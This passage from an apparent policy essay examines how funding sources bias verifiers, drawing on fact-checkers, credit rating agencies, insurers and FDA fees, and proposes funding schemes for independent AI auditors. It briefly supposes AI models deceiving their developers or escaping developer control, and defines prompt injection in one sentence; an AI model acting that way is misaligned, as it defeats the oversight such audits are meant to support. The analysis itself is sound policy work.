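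This barely shows in Full Fact's accounts for 2025. Total income rose slightly, to £3.05 million, and still included about £360,000 from Google. But only about 40% of this was core funding, which a charity can spend on whatever it needs. Funders had tied most of the rest to particular projects. The largest new grant, £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, is also for a new project, a benchmark of how accurate and reliable AI models are. Full Fact did own the fact-checking software it had built with Google's support, so it could keep developing it.

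Logically, a British company founded in 2017, combined human fact-checkers with AI software and raised almost £30 million. It sold fact-checking to Meta and TikTok, then lost both contracts. In February 2025 it laid off about 40 people, a fifth of its staff, according to a Sifted report that BeBeez republished. In July it went through a "pre-pack" administration, an insolvency procedure in which a company arranges the sale of its assets before administrators take over. The buyer was Kreatur, a company run by a former Logically director. The sale saved over 40 jobs according to Sifted's *Fact-checker Logically files for administration after losing TikTok and Meta contracts* (2025), and over 50 according to UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025).

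The lost contracts may not fully explain Logically's failure. According to BusinessCloud, a source told the Times of India that fact-checking for platforms "was not an attractive business" and that Logically had been winding it down in favor of corporate and government clients. The Spectator's *The decline of the fact checkers is something to celebrate* (2025) reports that former employees blamed strategic errors. When the International Fact-Checking Network assessed Logically for certification, only 31 of its more than 187 employees worked in the fact-checking unit. The link to the lost contracts is much clearer for that unit, Ireland-based Logically Facts, which stopped publishing in 2025 after it lost its Meta and TikTok revenue.

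### The critics' case

Some people think fact-checkers deserved to lose the money. Zuckerberg said they had become "too politically biased". The Spectator called fact-checking a political project by an elite that could not accept the 2016 votes for Brexit and Trump. It argued that a sincere effort to inform the public would have begun by the late 2000s.

It did begin by then. The *Post* column dates from that time, and the Duke lab counted 110 projects in 2014. American fact-checkers were not all on the left, since the conservative outlets The Daily Caller and The Dispatch both ran fact-checking operations. Fact-checkers could still be biased in which claims they choose to check. A critic can use the network's code to repeat a check and find a mistake in it, but not to find out which equally false claims the fact-checker ignored. To test for this bias, someone would have to draw a sample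 of false claims without the fact-checkers' help and see which ones they had checked.

Other critics doubt that fact-checks change anyone's mind. The network points to research in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that found fact-checks reduced belief in false claims for weeks and caused no backlash. This is good evidence that fact-checks work on people who read them, but weaker evidence that Meta's programme worked, because its effect also depended on how many users saw a label and how soon.

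User-written notes are the most serious alternative. Contributors don't have to be paid, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so it is harder to argue that the notes are one-sided. Meta's system has grown quickly. In September 2025 Meta reported that about 70,000 US contributors had written 15,000 notes, and that it had published about 6% of them. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and said it was labelling twice as many posts a day as it had under the old US programme.

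But notes tend to appear on different posts than fact-checks do. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X, which has run its own notes for longer. The posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its system was new and needed time. The test covers only claims that AFP chose to check, so it can't measure how many falsehoods the notes caught that AFP missed.

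Notes also depend on the work they are meant to replace. In September 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, because notes often rely on fact-checks (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)). AFP and the network made similar arguments, but Meta pays AFP and many of the network's members. The board's view carries more weight because Meta funds the board, which had little to gain by disagreeing with the company. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers, the people writing notes will probably have fewer fact-checks to cite.

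### How much one funder should provide

An AI evaluator that lives on one foundation or one AI company is in much the same position as Baatar's centre was. It can work out how exposed it is from four numbers:

**Reserve needed = funder's share of spending × monthly spending × (months to replace the money − months of notice)**

Suppose an evaluator spends $500,000 a month and one foundation covers 60% of it. The foundation leaves with three months' notice, and finding new money takes a year. To avoid cutting staff during the nine-month gap, the evaluator needs a reserve of 0.6 × $500,000 × 9, or $2.7 million. If its largest funder covered 25% and gave six months' notice, it would need $750,000. With a full year's notice, it would need no reserve for this purpose. A year is a reasonable estimate, since Full Fact had still not filled the gap eight months after announcing the loss of Google's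 money.

A reasonable rule is to keep every funder below a quarter of income and, for any funder above that, to require 12 months' notice or hold a reserve that covers the difference. The exact threshold is a judgement. Full Fact lost a little over a third of its income and had to cut a quarter of its staff, and an evaluator that loses a quarter of its specialists may be unable to finish its audits. Few fact-checkers would meet that limit, and a new evaluator with a single founding donor wouldn't, so in the early years the notice period and the reserve matter more than the funder's share of income.

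Funders who might leave for the same reason should count as one. This applies to two foundations whose money comes from shares in the same AI company, and to several government grants that one election could end.

The notice period also has to be enforceable. Meta's contracts with American fact-checkers reportedly had most of a year left when the company decided to end them, so a long contract offers little protection if the funder can cancel it early. A foundation can solve this by paying a year in advance. An AI company could put the year's fees into an account held by a third party, which would keep paying the evaluator if the company cancelled. The contract should also protect access to the company's models and staff for the same 12 months, because the evaluator can't finish the audit without them.

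## Letting the audited company pay: the case of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies don't have the money problems of fact-checkers. They charge the borrowers whose debt they rate, and they have so many customers that few could do much damage by leaving. Revenue at Moody's, one of the three big agencies, grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) report in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* But in 2008 and 2009 the agencies had to downgrade huge numbers of mortgage-related securities they had given their top grade.

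Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down to D for default. Most grades have three steps, or notches, such as A+, A and A-. Ratings of BBB- and above count as "investment grade".

### How borrowers came to pay

John Moody published a book of railroad bond ratings in 1909 and sold it to investors, so the ratings industry began with readers paying. Today a rating can move a bond's price just because regulations let some investors buy only highly rated bonds. No regulation relied on ratings in 1909, so Moody's ratings could move prices only if investors found them informative. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) studied the book's effects for this reason in *The Value of Ratings* and found that the market did respond.

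Moody's began charging issuers (the bonds' borrowers) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. The economist Lawrence White noticed that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. An agency that sells manuals loses sales when customers share copies, and consumer laboratories have the same problem.

Regulation helps explain why issuers were willing to pay so much for ratings, but photocopying fits the timing of the switch better. In 1936 a US regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and later rules tied the capital that some financial firms must hold to the ratings of their investments. A company that wants to borrow from these investors therefore needs a rating almost regardless of what it costs. But the 1936 rule was more than 30 years old when Moody's switched to charging issuers, and US regulators began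 officially designating rating agencies only in 1975, after S&P had switched too.

In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. The fee on a $500 million bond was therefore at most $212,500. If a better rating lowers the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, the company saves $500,000 a year and recovers the fee in about five months. The agency can publish the rating for free because the company, which gains most from it, has already paid. This issuer-pays model made verification very profitable, but the customer wants a high rating whether or not it is accurate.

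### Two agencies rating the same bonds

For four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, it rated the average bond lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy or safer bonds can't easily explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

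The average increase in S&P's ratings was about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. This suggests pressure from customers, since a general change of method should have affected the other bonds too.

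However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that issuer-paid agencies became better at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones, and predicted them sooner. Companies with the more optimistic ratings also later earned higher profits. The paper attributes these results to companies sharing more confidential information with an agency they have hired.

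Both studies could be right, because a fee can get an agency better information and also lead it to give a higher rating. AI auditors need confidential information too, but METR got it from four companies while funded by donations, so an auditor doesn't always have to be paid by a company to get access.

### The mortgage-era ratings

The worst failures involved collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into layers called tranches. The top tranche gets paid first, so it can be fairly safe even if some loans fail. The bank that arranges a CDO wants as much of it as possible to be rated AAA, because investors accept lower interest on AAA debt.

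Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, analyzed 916 CDOs using data from one of the big three rating agencies. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. According to their 2009 working version, the agency's share was higher than the model's in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the top fifth, it added almost nothing.

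The CDOs that received large adjustments suffered more downgrades than the rest. If analysts had overruled the model because of real knowledge about the loans, those CDOs should have held up as well as the others. The agency had also relaxed its standard for AAA: before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang calculate that correcting both problems would have lowered the average AAA tranche to BBB, and the working version of their paper puts the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion. By October 2008, Citigroup alone had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar assets, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010).

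The banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the model's result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

None of this proves that analysts knowingly sold high grades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Most analysts may have believed their adjustments were justified, which would make this an example of capture without intent.

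A second rating didn't protect investors in CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that tranches with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them, even though a security that two independent agencies rate AAA should be safer. The agencies also tended to adjust their ratings upward when their competitor used more lenient assumptions, so the second agency was apparently matching the first rather than checking it.

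### Does competition help?

When auditors' customers are the companies they audit, competition may mainly produce lenient verdicts, even though customers in most industries benefit when a new company enters the market.

Becker and Milbourn tested this on corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P long dominated that market, but Fitch, the third big agency, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time.

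Ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn found that company accounts predicted defaults just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so ratings there probably weren't worse because defaults were harder to predict. Verdict shopping is also an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Their preferred explanation is that an agency expecting smaller profits in future has less reason to protect its reputation now.

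This finding is contested. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reanalyzed Fitch's market share using a different adjustment for industry differences and found no link to higher ratings. The evidence on government debt is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also found that agencies tended to inflate ratings less when regulators put pressure on them.

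Car inspections offer clearer evidence, because there is a legal standard and far more data. New York State requires emissions tests but leaves them to private garages, which earn much more from repairs than from testing. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

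Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that means passing roughly one more out of every 100 cars that should fail. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, didn't respond to it, which suggests that fear of losing customers caused the leniency.

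The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, and a car with too many incomplete self-checks can't pass. The rules allowed two incomplete checks in cars from before model year 2001 and only one in newer cars. Competition raised the pass rate of the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones, so making a test harder to manipulate may do more good than reducing the number of testers. Competition can't be the main cause of cheating, since earlier studies in New York, California and Mexico estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

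### Why a certifier might reveal very little

A certifier can profit from vague verdicts even without competitors. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) shows this in a theoretical model where everyone trusts the certifier to follow its announced rules.

Suppose products are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally common, and only each seller knows what its product is worth. If the certifier passes everything, a certified product sells for the average value, $50. Buyers assume that a seller who avoids even this easy test has a worthless product, so every seller will pay up to $50 for the certificate. The certifier earns nearly $50 per seller without giving buyers any information about which products are better.

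If it published each product's exact value, sellers of poor products would have no reason to pay. Its most profitable fee would be $25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of $12.50 per seller. A seller with a $50 product would get $25 either way, because certification would leave $25 after the fee and buyers would pay $25 for an uncertified product, the average value of the worse half. In this example, it would earn four times as much by revealing nothing as by revealing everything.

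Real certifiers do fail some products, partly because buyers would eventually notice if they didn't. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This seems to contradict the evidence from garages, but his model assumes that certifiers always apply the rules they announce, and a garage can quietly break them. The model is a useful warning about an AI safety seal that every large developer gets, because each might gladly pay to avoid being the only one without it.

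### The arithmetic of verdict shopping

A company can get an inflated verdict even if every auditor is honest, as Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp explained in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Auditors make random errors, so some verdicts are too high and others too low. If a company hires several auditors and publishes only the best verdict, that verdict will usually be too high.

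Suppose an AI model's true safety score is 70 out of 100 and it needs 75 to pass. Each auditor's score is right on average, but the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three independent auditors, the highest score is on average about 0.85 standard deviations, or 4.2 points, above the true score.

| Auditors hired | Average inflation, in standard deviations | Average published score | Chance that the best score reaches 75 |
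|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 74.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 75.8 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.7 | 82% |

A reader who knew that the company had hired three auditors could subtract 4.2 points. But the company has no reason to mention the other two, so a reader who sees one good report can't tell how many audits it took to get it.

The inflation is smaller if the auditors tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variation in their errors is shared, the inflation with three auditors is 0.60 standard deviations instead of 0.85. It is larger when auditors are judging something complicated, because they disagree more. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why ratings shopping got worse as securities became more complex. Judgements about whether a frontier model would deceive its developers are probably at least as uncertain as judgements about a CDO.

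*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, agencies weigh the fee from an inflated rating against the damage to their reputation if the investment fails. They gain most from inflating ratings when many investors take ratings at face value, or during a boom, when few investments fail and mistakes stay hidden. Two agencies can then do more harm than one, because the issuer can choose between them.

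Shopping is fairly easy to prevent if companies have to register each audit before it begins and publish every result, including those from audits they cut short. Stopping auditors from becoming lenient to win the next contract is much harder, because a lenient auditor may never produce an unfavorable report to publish.

### The case for issuer-pays

Agencies say their reputation keeps them honest, since investors would ignore their ratings if they were often wrong, and issuers would then stop paying. There is some evidence for this. In a study cited by Becker and Milbourn, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison examined Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

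But reputation works slowly when nobody can check a forecast for years. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds 10 or even 20 years before the final repayment. By contrast, competition seems to improve accuracy among stock analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by the investors who use them. An AI auditor who judges the risk of a catastrophe to be very low may never find out whether that was right, because a catastrophe is unlikely whether the model's risk is 1% or 0.01%.

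Defenders also point out that investors have conflicts of their own. An insurer that already owns a bond doesn't want a downgrade, which could lower the bond's price or force the insurer to hold more capital. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Such upgrades would suit investors who want high returns without holding more capital. Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, told his board in October 2007 that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends" (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*). Charging investors may therefore not remove the bias when regulation rewards high ratings.

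stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* adds that S&P kept its ratings of old subprime mortgage securities too high between 2007 and 2009, when it had no new fees to win from them. The article blames a lack of skill. That is plausible, but an agency that quickly downgrades last year's deals also admits that it got them wrong and annoys the banks that might bring it new ones.

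The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-pays gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies got the order roughly right, which helps an investor choosing between two bonds but not one who is allowed to hold only AAA bonds and needs AAA to mean the same level of risk it used to. A regulator deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release has the same problem, because a model can be safer than another and still not be safe enough.

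Investor-paid agencies have stayed small. By 2008 three agencies, all paid mainly by issuers, had more than 90% of the market. This is good evidence that the issuer-pays model is better at keeping an agency in business, but weak evidence about which model produces better ratings.

### Private ratings for insurers

The old problem has returned, less visibly, in private credit, meaning loans that don't trade on public markets. US life insurers have moved a lot of money into these loans. Many have only a private letter rating, which the agency shows to the parties in the deal but doesn't publish. The borrower or the firm arranging the loan typically pays for the rating. A higher rating lets the insurer hold less capital, so the borrower, the arranger and the insurer can all benefit from a generous one. The insurer's customers bear part of the risk but can't see the rating.

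The market has grown quickly. Institutional Investor, citing the International Monetary Fund, reports that smaller specialist agencies rated about 7,000 private securities in 2023, up from about 2,000 in 2019. The big three rated about 1,000 in both years. According to a Moody's report described in *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks* (Recamara, 2026), US life insurers held $807 billion of private and illiquid bonds at the end of 2025, or 20% of their fixed-income investments, up from $685 billion a year earlier. Not all of these bonds have private letter ratings.

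The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller rating agencies may face commercial pressure to give better scores, which could lead to "inflated assessments of creditworthiness". *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (2025) reports that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letter ratings for about a quarter of their investments in 2024.

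In a 2024 paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate their rules, tried to measure rating inflation. It found that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than public ones, almost enough to turn a BBB-, the lowest investment grade, into an A-. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that the NAIC withdrew the paper after strong protests from private capital groups and newer agencies. As with NSS Labs' retraction, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the withdrawal was due to errors and how much to pressure, so the 2.74 figure is weak evidence.

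The other evidence is suggestive, but most of it comes from interested parties or is disputed. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports research that found ratings systematically too high in part of the market. Morningstar, which also rates private debt, says that academic research of this kind contains "errors and assumptions". Fitch has also criticized private ratings, but it competes with the agencies that issue them. One of those agencies, Kroll, objected furiously. In the Financial Times' *Rating agencies in public brawl over scores for private credit*, Ann Rutledge, a former Moody's analyst who now runs another agency, said that nobody was properly monitoring the growing risk. The BIS does not sell ratings, so its warning deserves more weight.

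Insurance regulators at the NAIC have begun to examine the credit risks of insurers' investments in data centres (Lucas 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). In September 2026 they were planning tighter solvency rules for $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit, with new checks on ratings and valuations (Rodriguez 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*).

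One of the few safeguards on public issuer-paid ratings is that anyone can compare them with later defaults. Becker and Milbourn used this comparison to show that rating quality had declined. Private ratings lack this safeguard because only the parties to a deal see them, so an agency can be wrong for years without losing its reputation. An AI company that pays for a confidential audit and announces only that it passed would create the same problem.

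### When an AI developer could pay

An AI developer can reasonably pay for a test that someone else could repeat, such as a test of whether a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. If the auditor is too generous, a government institute or a rival auditor can rerun the test and show this. It is much riskier for a developer to pay for an overall judgement that its safeguards are adequate. Such judgements leave room for adjustments like those in the CDO ratings, and there will never be a record of defaults to show which judgements were wrong.

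Even for repeatable tests, the terms of the contract matter a great deal. The developer should owe the full fee whatever the verdict and be unable to end the audit early to avoid a bad one. The developer should also register every audit before it starts and publish all the results. The auditor should fix the pass mark in advance and explain in writing every case where it overrules its own test results, so that outsiders can see whether nearly all the exceptions favor the customer. The developer may need copies of some tests for its own safety work, but the auditor should keep others secret. Banks had access to the rating software, which made it easy for them to design CDOs that only just passed.

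The developer also shouldn't choose the auditor alone. After the financial crisis, reformers proposed that a public board assign rating agencies to securities. A similar board could assign AI auditors while developers still paid for the audits.

The small number of frontier developers makes this harder. A rating agency loses little income when one ordinary issuer leaves. If six AI developers of equal size all hired the same auditor, each would provide 17% of its income, which is below the suggested limit of 25% for any single funder. If three auditors split those six customers evenly, each customer would provide half of its auditor's income. Adding auditors would therefore make each one more dependent on its customers and give developers more chances to shop around. Unless the developers pay into a common fund, an industry this small may not be able to support several competing auditors that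 can each afford to lose a client.

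## Drawing money from insurers, levies, endowments and governments

An AI auditor that can't cover its costs with money from readers, and shouldn't depend on fees from a few developers, needs another source of funding. Insurers have paid for safety tests since the age of steam, and levies, endowments and taxes have funded other verifiers for years. All of these make the auditor less dependent on the company it judges, but each payer also has its own interests.

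### Insurers who pay for the damage

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜVs, German inspection organizations that now also test cars and medical devices. In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1866. The boiler's owner pays a premium, and the insurer spends part of it on inspectors.

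Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 boilers. Each has a 1% chance of exploding a year, and an explosion costs the insurer $200,000, so it expects ten explosions and $2 million in claims. A basic inspection costs $500 per boiler, or $500,000 in total, and prevents half the explosions. The insurer saves $1 million in claims, or $500,000 after paying for the inspections. It wants the inspectors to be accurate because it loses money if they are careless and customers if they condemn sound boilers.

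Now suppose each explosion also does $1 million of damage to neighbors that the policy doesn't cover. A thorough inspection at $2,000 per boiler would prevent all ten explosions. It would cost $1.5 million more than the basic inspection and prevent $6 million more damage, but the insurer would save only $1 million of that, so it would choose the basic inspection. Insurers want tests that accurately predict the losses they bear, and they have little reason to pay for finding anything else.

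Insurers also have to be able to price the risk. With ten boiler explosions a year, an insurer can compare inspected boilers with uninspected ones and work out how large a discount to give for an inspection. If accidents are very rare or the technology changes every few months, the insurer has to guess.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the crash testers

American fire insurers had a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. They were paying for fires and wanted to know which devices caused them. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, persuaded insurers to fund a small testing laboratory, which grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

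Over the following decades, fees from manufacturers replaced the insurers' money. UL's commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed its shares in New York in April 2024 at $28 each. The sale raised about $946 million for UL's nonprofit side, which owned the shares and kept control. UL is perhaps the most successful verifier to have started with insurers' money, but it reached its size by charging the companies whose products it checks. Insurers can get a laboratory started and make its mark valuable, and manufacturers may then be willing to pay for its work. The laboratory then needs protection from its customers' influence, as a credit rating agency does.

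The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers set up in 1959, never made that change. Insurers and their associations still fund it. It generally buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the results free of charge, so a manufacturer can't withhold the product or shop for a more lenient laboratory. Car insurers face a steady stream of claims, which gives them a lasting reason to pay for the tests. Although they compete with each other, they fund the tests together, which keeps each from waiting for someone else to do it.

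The institute has been willing to embarrass large companies. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. Eight of the first 11 models tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury cars, got one of the two lowest ratings. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, but some did so only on the driver's side. In 2016 the institute reported the results of passenger-side crashes for seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. It then added a passenger-side test. The insurers that fund the institute pay for injuries on both sides of the car, so it has good reason to look for this kind of cheating.

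The funders' interests still affect what the institute studies. For years it also ran low-speed bumper tests and published the repair bills, which matter more to insurers than to public safety.

### Why AI is hard to insure

Insurers have so far been more eager to limit their exposure to AI than to pay for testing it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI losses has no AI claims to reduce, so it has no reason to fund an audit.

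The main difficulty is that many customers may suffer the same loss at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure this year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 claims, give or take 10 or 20, and can safely plan for $130 million in losses. If the companies all use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. An insurer that charges $120 million in premiums could survive the first kind of risk for decades, but a single failure of the second kind could bankrupt it.

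Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will offer large discounts to AI companies that pass credible audits, but they recognize that this is hard because the risks are systemic and global. They want liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm. Liability can give a developer a reason to buy insurance, but it can't make the developer pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, the victims will bear most of the loss, and any insurance policy the developer buys will have a limit far below either figure.

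Insurance looks more workable for companies that deploy AI agents, where ordinary mistakes happen often enough for insurers to count them. AIUC is a startup that sells certification, auditing and insurance for agents. A consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed its standard, AIUC-1, according to Schellman, the first authorized AIUC-1 auditor. KPMG put one of its AI systems through more than 900 technical tests to get certified. The tests covered invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Since June 2026, certified companies can display an AIUC-1 mark on the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that works on cloud and AI security.

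The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, and AIUC now jointly offer AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. The joint offering includes new technical tests every quarter, which makes sense for AI products that change so often. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called it a promising step, but added that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence. Desai runs Schellman, so she has a commercial interest in demand for these audits.

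Although an insurance company is involved, AIUC-1 works much like any other certificate that the audited party pays for. AIUC also authorizes the auditors itself, and no outside body accredits AIUC. AIUC-1 would resemble boiler insurance if AIUC had to pay a substantial share of the claims arising from the agents it certifies, because every lenient certificate could then cost it money. If other insurers carry nearly all the risk while AIUC earns fees, its incentives are closer to those of a rating agency. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore ask who pays when a certified agent fails, and up to what amount.

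Even a strict version of AIUC-1 would mainly protect the customers of AI agents. A bank could use it to check whether a customer-service agent leaks account details, but not whether a frontier developer's internal models could escape the developer's control. Insurers could pay for much of the testing that protects customers, but testing for loss of control concerns losses they can't price and wouldn't fully bear.

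### Drug-review fees as a levy

A levy raises money whether or not the payer wants the test. Since 1992, US law has required drug companies to pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can go on sale. An application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and companies also pay an annual fee for approved products. The application fee doesn't depend on whether the FDA approves the medicine, and the company can't take its application to a friendlier American regulator.

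The industry accepted the fees because slow reviews were costing it more. If a new drug will earn $500 million a year, each month of delay postpones about $42 million in sales, nine times the application fee. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, and Congress has renewed the programme every five years. Fees now pay most of the cost of reviewing drugs.

No single company can punish the FDA by leaving, but the industry as a whole has considerable influence. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, so the finding is not conclusive, but the worry is reasonable. A levy removes the threat of losing one client, but the agency may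 still come to treat speed, which its funders want, as its main duty.

The law limits the FDA's dependence on fees by letting it collect them only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug reviews above a minimum. Congress also has to authorize the collection each year. During the 2018–2019 government shutdown, the FDA could keep reviewing applications companies had already paid for, but it couldn't accept new ones that required a fee. So even a profitable levy can stop for political reasons, and fees saved from earlier years then keep the reviewers at work.

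### A pooled fund for AI audits

Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar arrangement for AI, but theirs would be voluntary at first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, would bring its founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. An independent nonprofit would run the new fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the auditors, so a company couldn't cancel an auditor's contract because it disliked the verdict.

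Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

Spending has grown a great deal since they wrote in July 2025. The table applies the same rate to the forecasts that three of the largest spenders gave investors in early 2026. It leaves out Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June.

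| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | Contribution at 0.05% | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | $100 million | 40% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $87.5–92.5 million | 36% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $57.5–67.5 million | 25% |
| Total | $490–520 billion | $245–260 million | |

The top of the range has doubled in about a year, and every further $10 billion of spending would add $5 million. Meta's contribution would probably keep growing, since its forecasts imply that it must raise hundreds of billions of dollars (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*).

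These figures are too high if the fund applies its rule strictly, because the rule covers only spending on general-purpose AI. The estimates use companies' total capital spending, which for Amazon includes warehouses. Amazon would owe $50 million if half of its spending counted. The companies would have to report the AI share themselves, and each would have a reason to understate it.

Capital spending is also a poor guide to who develops the riskiest models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the cost of building the data centers they use appears in other companies' accounts. Read literally, the levy would charge Amazon for chips that Anthropic uses, and Anthropic might pay very little. Charging for computing power whether a company owns or rents it would fix this, as long as the fund didn't count the same chips twice.

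Setting the levy from a budget would be better than fixing a percentage. For US drug reviews, the law sets how much money the programme should raise, and the FDA then calculates the fees. If AI audits need $50 million a year and companies' capital spending is $505 billion, the rate should be about 0.01%. A rate of 0.05% would raise around $250 million, which is probably more than the few qualified auditors now available could spend well. If capital spending fell by half after a bad year, the fund could double the rate instead of laying off half its auditors.

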